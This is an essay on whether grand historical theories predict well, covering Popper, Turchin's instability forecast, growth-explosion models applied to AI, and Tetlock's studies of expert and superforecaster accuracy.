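Historians and social scientists also predict from large patterns, but they usually know far more about the past than the futurists did, and a few have tested their patterns on many societies. These writers typically select past cases, find a pattern in them (a cycle, a series of stages or a law), decide where the present falls in it, and extend it into the future.

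Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to the statistical study of history, took all four steps in one sentence of a 2010 letter to the journal *Nature*. He wrote that the United States had had "50-year instability spikes" around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another "could be due around 2020" (quoted in Davies 2023, *Peter Turchin's empty prophecies*). His cases are three outbreaks of unrest and his pattern is a cycle, though three outbreaks give only two intervals from which to estimate its length.

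Other writers have found different patterns in much the same past. Davies mentions the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev, who saw long waves of productivity growth that rise with new technologies and then fade. Davies also mentions the Marxist historian Giovanni Arrighi, who saw a series of leading states whose periods of dominance grew shorter and each ended in a financial crisis. In 2010, a follower of Kondratiev might have looked for America's next wave of growth, while a follower of Arrighi would have expected China to replace America as the leading state.

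### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that this whole enterprise was mistaken. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he used "historicism" to mean the view that social science should discover the laws or rhythms of history and use them to predict its course. His argument against it has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
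3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, meaning no scientific theory of historical development that supports predictions.
5. Therefore, historicism cannot achieve its main aim.

Popper supported the second step with a logical argument. Anyone who predicted a discovery in full would have to state it, and would then already have made it. For example, a physicist who predicted the theory of relativity in 1890, equations included, would have discovered it then. Popper extended the argument to any predictor, including a computer, because none can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

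This reasoning applies to the content of discoveries, but the third step of Popper's argument needs more than that. Insurers forecast how many policyholders will die next year without knowing which ones. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, put forward Moore's law as a forecast in 1975, and it roughly held for decades, though nobody then could have described the chips of 2005. Forecasters can also predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing how, as they did when they put probabilities on an AI system winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Popper's argument therefore doesn't rule out forecasting rates.

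Popper had a separate objection that does bear on rates. He distinguished trends from laws, which hold whenever their conditions are met. A trend lasts only as long as the circumstances behind it, so one that has lasted for centuries can end within a decade. Anyone who extends a trend needs a reason to think those circumstances will continue, and human history is a single case. Popper remarks, in a passage reproduced by the blog Farnam Street, that even the most careful observation of one caterpillar won't help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. Someone who has watched other caterpillars can predict it easily, so this objection is weaker against theorists who compare many societies.

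Popper accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. Mises Wire, the online magazine of the Mises Institute, mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies and did not claim they were inevitable. That may answer Popper's criticism, but a tendency that other forces can cancel at any time is of little use to a forecaster without some estimate of its strength.

The argument is most convincing for long-range forecasts that depend on one particular discovery, and many technology forecasts depend on both a rate of progress and such a discovery. Kurzweil could extend the falling price of computation into the 2020s, but to predict when a machine would match human intelligence, he also had to know how much computation that would take, which depends on programs nobody had written yet.

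### Great powers, democracy and growth

Paul Kennedy, a British historian at Yale, studied five centuries of great powers in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He argued that military strength depends in the long run on relative economic strength, and that leading states tend to take on more commitments than their economies can support. He called this "imperial overstretch" and thought the United States was at risk of it. He also expected Japan and China to keep gaining.

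China did rise, and by the mid-2010s its economy was larger than America's after adjusting for price differences. But Japan's growth stalled soon after the book appeared. Kennedy also wrote that the Soviet Union's problems did not mean it was close to collapse, and it dissolved in 1991. With its huge army and weak economy, the Soviet Union was arguably a better example of overstretch than the United States, so his theory described a real danger but did not let him predict which country would succumb first. The American share of world output at market exchange rates is still around a quarter, not far below its level in 1987. Kennedy gave no date or size for the American decline, and by 2002 he was writing that no country had ever been so much more powerful than the others.

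Francis Fukuyama, then a US State Department official, based his prediction on a theory that history moves through stages. In his summer 1989 essay "The End of History?", he argued that liberal democracy had defeated its ideological rivals and might be the final form of human government. He did not mean that wars and other events would stop. The Berlin Wall fell a few months later, and many countries became democracies over the next fifteen years. The trend then reversed, and Freedom House, which monitors democracy, found that more countries lost freedom than gained it in every year from 2006 to 2024.

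This reversal counts against a simple prediction that democracy would keep spreading, but not clearly against Fukuyama, who had written that the victory was mainly one of ideas and still incomplete in practice. His claim would fail if a rival system attracted people across the world as communism once did. Whether China's system does so is a matter of judgment, and he set no deadline for a rival to appear. Ten years after the essay, he conceded that history could not end while natural science continued, because biotechnology might change human nature. This is close to the first step of Popper's argument.

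For *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris built an index of social development and scored East and West back to the end of the last ice age. The index combined energy use, the size of the largest city, military capacity and information technology. The West scored about 900 points in 2000 and the East about 565. If both scores kept rising as they had in the twentieth century, the East would catch up in 2103, when each would have around 5,000 points.

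It's much too early to judge the predicted date, but the size of the projected rise already shows a problem with the method. A gain of 4,000 points in a century would be more than four times the total gain since the ice age. Morris understood this and doubted that the trends could continue. He thought the century would more likely end either in a transformation of the kind Kurzweil describes or in a collapse. We can't tell which from the index, and in either case whether East or West leads might no longer matter much.

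The economist Robert Gordon made the most easily tested of these forecasts. According to *Debt supercycle versus secular stagnation* (Rogoff, 2024), Gordon argued in a 2016 book that inventions with a large economic effect were becoming scarcer, and he saw no end to the trend. He compared this with the century after 1870, when Americans got electricity, cars and running water, improvements that a country can make only once. He projected that output per hour would grow by about 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040.

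Recent US productivity growth seemed to support him. It was over 2.8% a year in the decade ending in 2005 and about half that afterwards (Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock, 2020). But Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies digital technology, argued with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019) that the main cause of the slowdown was probably delay, because firms need years to reorganise around a new technology before it raises measured productivity.

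Brynjolfsson and Gordon bet on productivity growth. Under the terms given in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in US private nonfarm business averages over 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. According to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), productivity rose by 2.7% in 2024, compared with an average of 1 to 1.5% since the early 2000s. If 2024 were the only such year in the decade and growth in the other nine were 1.5%, the average would be 1.62% and Gordon would win. Three years at 2.7% would raise the average to 1.86%, and Brynjolfsson would win.

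Both men made predictions that could be proved wrong, which people with theories of history rarely do. Still, the bet only partly tests their beliefs. If growth averages 1.7%, Gordon will win even though that is well above what his 2016 projection suggested. The bet also began just before the pandemic, which distorted the figures by putting many low-wage employees out of work.

### Turchin's forecast and how he checked it

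Turchin went furthest in making a theory of history testable. In the same 2010 letter, he forecast that unrest would probably grow in both the United States and western Europe over the next ten years. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) explains the theory behind the forecast and checks the result.

The theory comes from the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who compared revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds slowly and measurably, while the trigger that releases it is more or less unpredictable. Turchin calculated the pressure as an index, Ψ, by multiplying three factors:

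Ψ = mass mobilisation × elite mobilisation × state fiscal distress

| Factor | How Turchin calculated it |
|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation | (1 ÷ relative wage) × share of people living in cities × share aged 20–29 |
| Elite mobilisation | (1 ÷ relative elite income) × elites per government post |
| State fiscal distress | (national debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government |

Relative wage is workers' pay divided by GDP per person, and relative elite income is elites' income divided by the same figure. Because the factors are multiplied together, an increase in one magnifies the effect of the others. If debt rises from 60% to 90% of GDP and distrust from 70% to 80%, fiscal distress rises from 0.42 to 0.72, and the whole index rises by 71% even if the wage and elite factors stay the same.

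To check the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev used an international archive that counts riots and anti-government demonstrations of roughly a hundred people or more. In the United States, both became about ten times as frequent after 2010, and the pattern was similar in Britain. Unrest also increased sharply in France, Italy and Spain. It had previously been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so the usual baseline forecasts of "no change" and "the trend continues" would both have been wrong.

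Davies thinks Turchin "lucked out" because the pandemic and the protests over the murder of George Floyd came in 2020. That is a fair complaint about the journalists who hailed Turchin as a prophet that year, but it doesn't explain the result, because Turchin and Korotayev finished their main analysis in January 2020 with data that ended in 2018. Davies's better point is that the financial crisis and political polarisation were already straining the United States in 2010. More unrest might then have seemed quite likely to anyone who thought about it. We can't tell whether it did, because nobody recorded a range of other people's forecasts at the time. Turchin and Korotayev cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that violence was declining, but the view of one author defending his own thesis is a poor baseline.

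The choice of measure matters more, because the 2010 forecast did not say what would count as instability, and Turchin helped choose the measure after most of the decade had passed. Riots had dominated the unrest of the 1960s, but after 2010 there were five peaceful demonstrations for every riot. The theory is supposed to explain revolutions, civil wars and political violence, and a large increase in peaceful protest is only weak evidence about those. Turchin and Korotayev also compared the archive with an independent database of American political violence, but only for 1920 to 2010, so they did not cross-check the later rise on which the whole result depends.

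It is also unclear which theory the forecast tested. Turchin and Korotayev say that it came from the index and not from the 50-year cycle, and they warn against forecasting by counting the years since the last outbreak. Yet Turchin counted those years in his letter. He also mentioned wages and inequality, as the Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?* reported at the time, but he did not publish the details of the American model until 2013. In addition, the spike that the 50-year cycle predicts for around 1820 never came. The explanation given is that favourable conditions suppressed it, which may be true, but allowing such exceptions makes the cycle harder to refute.

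The timing of unrest in Europe raises a further doubt. Unrest had peaked at quite different times in the five countries, but after 2010 it rose in all of them almost together. This is surprising if each country's pressures build at their own pace. A shared shock such as the financial crisis would explain it more simply, as would the spread of social media. Turchin and Korotayev had full models for only two of the countries, and they admit that connected modern states are not independent tests.

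The forecast deserves some credit for predicting a change in trend that simple extrapolation would have missed. But it was one success, it had no stated probability, and the measure used to judge it was chosen later. According to Davies, Turchin's 2023 book *End Times* projects a violent 2020s, then about forty calmer years and another outbreak of violence around 2070, unless reforms break the cycle. Fixing the measure and the threshold for the 2030s now would provide a much better test.

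### Ten thousand years of growth

Some of the most influential predictions about AI also start from history, specifically the history of economic growth. They rely on a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and the higher output supports more people. This loop makes growth speed up as the economy gets larger.

An early version reached its predicted date last month. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to almost two thousand years of population estimates. The formula sets population equal to 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − year) to the power 0.99, so population becomes infinite in late 2026. They gave the date as Friday, November 13. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the real margin of error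 was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, adds that von Foerster did not believe population would become infinite and expected some limit to intervene.

One did, but the formula worked well for longer than its fate suggests (populations are in billions).

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
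| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

In 1990, thirty years after it was made, the forecast was still within 6% of the actual population. But the population growth rate had peaked in 1968 and was already falling, because richer families were having fewer children. The feedback loop had broken, though for decades this was visible only in the growth rate and not in the total population.

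David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to the total value of world output. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and added random shocks, so that the model could produce many alternative histories. Without the shocks, the main equation is

growth rate = s × (output)^B

Growth is exponential at a constant rate if B is 0, but if B is above 0, growth speeds up as output rises, and output becomes infinite after a finite time. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55. His median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

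Roodman does not believe in infinite output either. He takes the result to mean that a very large acceleration is possible, most plausibly through AI, and that the economy may be unstable. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the boom turned into a collapse.

The date is quite sensitive to recent growth. In the equation without shocks, the time left until infinity is 1 ÷ (B × the current growth rate). To reach infinity in 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had doubled in the previous 19 years, which is about 3.7% a year, and that rate gives a date of roughly 2070. When Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data, he also found that growth since 1990 was slower than the model predicted, though growth in the nineteenth century was much faster.

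In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson described history as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady rate. By his estimate, the economy of hunters doubled about every 224,000 years, that of farmers every 909 years, and the industrial economy every 6.3 years once it was fully under way. The shift to farming made growth about 246 times faster, and the shift to industry made it about 144 times faster again. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. Roodman, replying to a critic of such models, quotes Hanson's conclusion that "very large changes are actually to be expected within the next century".

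That forecast rests on two jumps, and the estimated doubling time for industry is much shorter than the 19 years the last doubling took. The method also gives no reason to expect a third jump. Hanson's figures can be used to estimate how large another jump might be, but not how likely it is.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence for premodern growth in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found almost nothing to show that the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend. The economist Michael Kremer had made the classic case for such a trend in 1993, but as far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. The better datasets were, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration. Garfinkel concluded that a single transition to faster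 growth fits the evidence at least as well, and that we mostly don't know how fast premodern economies grew.

One commenter who favoured continuous acceleration accepted much of this. A 50% error in the estimated population of the year 1 would be enough to remove the apparent acceleration after that date, and the real error could be larger. But the commenter argued that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, when the data are better, and that a model with several jumps should fit better because it has more parameters. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, although any value above 0 leads to an explosion. But he agreed that growth may come in episodes, and that these could all be over.

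Karnofsky used the accelerating pattern in his "most important century" series to argue that AI capable of doing research would restart the feedback loop between ideas and output. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, he calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit and says he is far from confident about it. His argument can hold without the ancient data, because it depends mostly on AI systems doing the work of researchers and increasing in number as output grows. But it is then an argument about AI, to which ten thousand years of history add little support.

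### Electricity as the comparison

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use a much shorter stretch of history. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species. They expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work.

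Electricity is an example of the delay. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, yet electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and did not pass half until around 1920. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The economic historian Paul David has described how the big gains came after they redesigned their buildings around many small motors.

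Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede more in their version of this view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. They ask whether regulators could speed up testing without making it less safe.

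People who expect steady growth and people who expect accelerating growth can both find support in the past because they start their comparisons at different dates. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, while the growth of world output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years.

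| Comparison | Pattern | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE | Growth rises with output | Explosive growth, perhaps around 2047 |
| The arrival of farming and industry | Two sudden jumps in growth | A third jump, with output doubling in days or weeks |
| The Industrial Revolution alone | One transition | No special reason to expect another |
| Leading economies for 150 years | Steady growth | More steady growth |
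| Electricity and the internet | Large effects after long delays | Change over decades |

More history won't settle which row applies. AI may do much of the work of improving AI, which electricity did not do for itself, and in this respect AI is more like a growing population of inventors. But the comparison with electricity is stronger for adoption, because AI also has to spread through existing firms, hospitals and governments.

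### What would tell the two views apart

Better benchmark scores won't show which of the two views is right, since both predict them. The bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson won't either. Brynjolfsson would win if productivity grew by 2.5% a year, but a boom of that size would be much like the one computers brought in the 1990s, and the comparison with electricity would lead us to expect such a boom.

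Total economic growth would distinguish between them, but only late. The commenter on Garfinkel's post imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. If it doubled every year, it would add about ten percentage points to annual growth once it made up 10% of the economy, which would be hard to miss. Five years earlier, it would make up only about 0.3% of the economy and add 0.3 points, which could easily be lost among normal fluctuations. Economists who want an early warning should therefore measure how fast the most automated industries are growing, and whether they keep doubling as they get larger or slow down when they run short of power, equipment or customers.

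A more direct test is whether AI can do research without people choosing the questions and judging the results. Kapoor and colleagues say AI now does well on tasks with easily checked answers but much less well on open-ended ones. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the trial with newer models. If reviewers start to accept such papers, and laboratories that use the agents improve their models faster than before with the same staff and computing power, those results will support the feedback loop much better than ancient population figures can.

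The other measurement is the delay between AI becoming able to do a task and organisations using it for that task. On the slow view, this delay should remain long even as the models improve, especially in medicine and other regulated fields. If the time from a drug's discovery to its approval fell from many years to one or two, or if firms began to reorganise around each new model within months, electricity would be a poor guide. Kapoor and colleagues have not said how short the delay would have to be to change their minds, which makes their view harder to test.

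## Experts and superforecasters in scored tournaments

Turchin tested one theory with one forecast. To learn whether people who reason from a big theory usually predict better or worse than others, a researcher has to ask many people for probabilities on the same questions and wait for the outcomes. Philip Tetlock started doing this in 1984, when he was the youngest member of a committee that discussed Soviet intentions. According to David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he was struck that the eminent experts there flatly contradicted one another and ignored counterarguments. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled that political advisers on both the left and the right made wrong predictions about the Soviet Union in the 1980s and explained them away.

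### Twenty years of expert forecasts

Tetlock recruited 284 experts who averaged more than 12 years' experience in their specialties. Most of their forecasts had resolved by 2003, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as the largest party in a country's legislature losing that position at the next election, keeping it, or strengthening it. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, also gives the example of economic growth being below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, so a rating of 7 meant a 70% chance.

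This format explains why some writers say the study had about 28,000 forecasts and others say 82,361. The larger number counts every probability. Dividing it by three gives about 27,500 questions answered, though a few questions did not have exactly three outcomes. On average, each expert gave about 290 probabilities, covering nearly a hundred questions.

Each expert answered questions about two countries inside their field and two outside it, so Tetlock could compare specialists with well-informed outsiders. He also compared both groups with mechanical rules, including one that gave every outcome an equal chance, the "dart-throwing chimp" of many newspaper articles. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the results on a combined measure, where higher scores are better.

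| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Base rates from the recent past (two versions) | −0.045 and −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | −0.01 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| The period's true base rates | 0.00 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Extending each case's own recent trend (two versions) | 0.025 and 0.035 |
| Statistical models | 0.07 |

The scores appear to be discrimination minus calibration error. If so, a score of zero is what someone would get by always forecasting the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. The experts as a group scored about zero. They beat the strategy of assigning equal chances to every outcome by only 0.01, and they did worse than the simple rule of predicting that whatever had been happening in a country would continue. The statistical models, which predicted each quantity from its own recent values and those of related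 quantities, explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%.

Specialists had almost no advantage over outsiders. According to figures that Open Philanthropy reproduces from the book, both groups' forecasts for three to five years ahead explained about 13% of the variation in outcomes. The outsiders were slightly better calibrated. Their stated probabilities typically differed from actual frequencies by 14 percentage points, compared with 16 for the specialists.

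### What the chimp comparison leaves out

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that the book's study showed that specialists struggled to beat outsiders, and had trouble beating base rates on some topics, such as changes of leader and economic indicators. They reject the conclusion many people drew from the book, that experts know nothing. They write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done, and that the study did not show their forecasts to be no better than a chimp's.

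The outsiders who tied with the experts were highly educated professionals, so the tie doesn't reflect badly on the experts. Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts. Kay notes that the students worked from a one-page summary of the issues, and concludes that a little knowledge greatly improves forecasts and that further expertise adds little.

The choice of questions also helped the chimp, Tetlock's stand-in for random guessing. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the questions were hard and that the answer options excluded absurd forecasts. The chimp couldn't predict economic growth of a million per cent, for example, because it had to choose among three reasonable ranges. The experts would have beaten it by more on easier questions. But the objection doesn't excuse their poor showing against trend extrapolation, which was tested on the same questions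 and options.

Tetlock is partly responsible for the popular summary because he has often used the chimp comparison himself. In a class published by Edge (2015), he said it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than the chimp at five years. He also wrote in a later book that accuracy in the study "declined toward chance five years out", but the decline was slight. Specialists' forecasts explained about 16% of the variation at one or two years and about 13% at longer ranges.

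### Foxes and hedgehogs

The experts differed widely in accuracy, and Tetlock looked for the reason. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and being on the left or the right made no significant difference. The strongest predictor was style of thinking, which he measured with a questionnaire. He used the labels "fox" and "hedgehog" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had borrowed them from an ancient Greek line about the fox that knows many things and the hedgehog that knows one big thing.

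Tetlock describes hedgehogs as people who extend one big idea into new areas, lose patience with those who don't understand it, and are confident that they forecast well. Foxes combine many small pieces of knowledge, distrust grand schemes, and doubt that politics is very predictable. Most people fall somewhere between the two.

Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs. Hedgehogs had some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, but they lost more through overconfidence than they gained from it, so they scored below the chimp overall. Discrimination can't be negative, so their score of −0.025 requires a calibration error of at least 0.025, or a typical gap of about 16 percentage points between the probabilities they gave and how often the events happened. They often gave outcomes probabilities of 0% or 100%, and they predicted change too often.

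More surprisingly, hedgehogs did worse inside their own fields than outside them, while foxes did better inside theirs. In a review of the book, titled *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that hedgehogs were especially weak on long-term questions in their specialties. LeCompte suggests that errors in a rigid worldview grow as hedgehogs project it further ahead, and that learning more makes them less flexible.

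Tetlock's data on how experts changed their minds support the second explanation. He asked some of them beforehand how likely an event would be if their own view of the world was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was right. He could then use Bayes' theorem to calculate from those answers how much the outcome should change their confidence in their view.

| | After a wrong forecast | After a correct forecast |
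|---|---|---|
| Foxes | 59% of the required change | 60% |
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |

Suppose a surprise should reduce an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%. At these average rates, a fox would drop to about 62% and a hedgehog only to about 74%. Hedgehogs learned about four times as much from their successes as from their failures. Someone who does that for years in one field will become more confident even if the theory is wrong, and will know many facts to defend it with. This is an interpretation, since Tetlock did not follow individual hedgehogs from the start of their careers, but it fits the pattern.

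The experts who were wrong made much the same excuses as the futurists. They said that the event had nearly happened, that it would happen later, or that theirs had been the right mistake to make given the stakes. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these defences. Giving credit for difficult questions did not close the gap, and giving credit for near misses closed it only when he made the allowance implausibly large. Experts also rarely excused a rival's errors on the same grounds.

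### Rare hits and false alarms

Hedgehogs foresaw some events that few others expected. Tetlock gave the examples of civil war in Yugoslavia, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. But hedgehogs also made a great many equally dramatic predictions that were wrong, including a global depression, a nuclear attack by a developing country, and a rise in the Dow Jones share index to 36,000 (it was below 13,000 when he spoke).

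A Brier score penalizes a false alarm and a miss equally if the errors are the same size, whereas a government might accept twenty false alarms to get one warning of a war. That is a reasonable argument for listening to hedgehogs, although it doesn't make their probabilities more accurate. Listening to them helps only if preparing for each alarm takes few resources, because hedgehogs with different theories give different warnings and nobody knows beforehand which one to act on. LeCompte reports that no reasonable bonus for the hedgehogs' correct bold predictions made up for their wrong ones.

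An easier way to use hedgehogs' forecasts is to average them. When Tetlock did this, the result was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. Collins notes that the average fox forecast beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the average hedgehog forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. The hedgehogs' theories pointed in different directions, so averaging largely cancelled out their extreme errors, a benefit that someone who reads only one hedgehog doesn't get.

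### How far this tests grand narratives

Tetlock ran the closest thing so far to a direct test of narrative thinking. He asked people who apply one big idea to everything, and people who don't, to give probabilities on the same questions, and he scored thousands of their answers.

Even so, it tested a habit of mind and not the theories themselves. A hedgehog may have answered a particular question about inflation without consulting any theory of history. Nor did Tetlock assign anyone at random to think like a fox, so some other difference between the groups might explain part of the gap. (His findings on famous experts and on scenario exercises bear more on why people believe forecasts.)

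The subject matter is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in technology. Most of the questions concerned elections, economic policy, growth and armed conflict in about sixty countries. The closest to technology were two special exercises, one on the NASDAQ share index and the fortunes of firms such as Microsoft and Amazon, and one on carbon dioxide emissions. Because the price of computation fell for decades, a steadier pattern than changes of the party in power, a hedgehog whose one big idea was Moore's law might have done very well on questions about chips. But technology forecasters can also be overconfident, as Kahn and Wiener were in their list of innovations, and slow to correct themselves, as Kurzweil seems to have been in defending his 2009 predictions.

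Some hedgehogs objected that five years was too short. They said the large trends they saw would prevail eventually, even if no one could predict particular events along the way. Tetlock replied that their theories contradicted one another, so at most a few could be right about the long run, though he could not check which ones until much later.

### The forecasts that waited 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, the last of which resolved in 2022. In both years he asked whether particular countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and carry out a test. In 1997 he also asked whether particular borders would change, through secession or otherwise.

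Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and his colleagues classed them as specialists mainly by what they said about their own careers and publications. This gave four nuclear specialists in the first group and eleven in the second, along with nine specialists on borders. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They had to choose from eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and about 65% of their answers were zero.

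The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better. The "no change" rule gives every event a probability of zero. The base-rate rule uses the true frequency of change, which gives it an unfair advantage because nobody knew that frequency at the time.

| Topic and range | Share that changed | "No change" | True base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
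| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists did well. Over 25 years they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. The non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists also exaggerated the danger less than the non-specialists did. When they put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-specialists. Tetlock and his colleagues had expected the specialists to exaggerate more, because doing so makes their work seem important. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare and that North Korea was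 "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

Specialists had no advantage on the border questions. All the forecasters beat the mechanical rules, but they underestimated how often borders would change, and their errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as on the nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the underlying science. A country needs certain materials and skills to build a bomb, and other countries can watch for them, while political scientists know of few comparable requirements for a secession.

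The forecasters also had trouble with arithmetic that matters for any long-range forecast. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance in five years becomes 41% in 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts too little as the period lengthened. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. A forecaster who thinks in terms of "a slight risk" can easily give nearly the same number for 2030 and 2050.

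### People who expected a new era

The 1997 group also answered a question much closer to grand historical narrative. They used a nine-point scale to say whether world politics was going through a historic transformation that would make the old contest for power irrelevant, or that contest would continue. Tetlock and his colleagues linked the first view to Fukuyama's idea of the end of history.

They expected people who believed in the transformation to think nuclear weapons would matter less, but those people saw a higher risk of nuclear war. Expecting continuity correlated with giving a lower probability of nuclear war, at 0.37 for the next ten years and 0.43 for the next 25, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Perhaps people who think an era is ending expect upheaval of every kind, though the data don't test that guess.

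No nuclear war had happened by 2022, so lower probabilities earned better scores, which favours forecasters who expected continuity. But this is a single outcome, and a different one would have reversed the ranking. The nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, against 13% for the others, and scored better. If a war had broken out in those ten years, their Brier score on the nuclear-war questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and his colleagues point to expertise and confidence in deterrence when they discuss who was most accurate about nuclear war, not to views about a new era. The finding is at most weak evidence that belief in a historic transformation doesn't help.

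Tetlock and his colleagues acknowledge that the samples were tiny, the measure of expertise was crude and the probability scale was too coarse for rare events. They also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a chance, which they describe as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The successes on nuclear weapons involve only three countries, two of which count twice because both groups answered questions about them.

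The specialists kept their lead when the researchers counted only the three countries that built a bomb, so it did not come only from easy predictions, such as that Sweden would not build one. Someone who predicted a bomb for every country would also do well on that check, but the specialists raised fewer false alarms too. They seem to have had real foresight over 25 years, though on one topic where experts understood the causes fairly well.

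### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's first study recorded how well experts forecast on their own. He had promised them anonymity, so their reputations were not at stake. Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) points out that having people judge alone is hardly an ideal way to forecast. In the same year, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year tournament to find out how much better people could do. Five university-based teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won.

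The intelligence services chose the questions, which all had precise wording and a closing date. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The organisers looked for events that a sensible person would give a 10% to 90% chance. Scoring requires precise wording, but nobody knows how much it improved the forecasts, because every team had the same questions.

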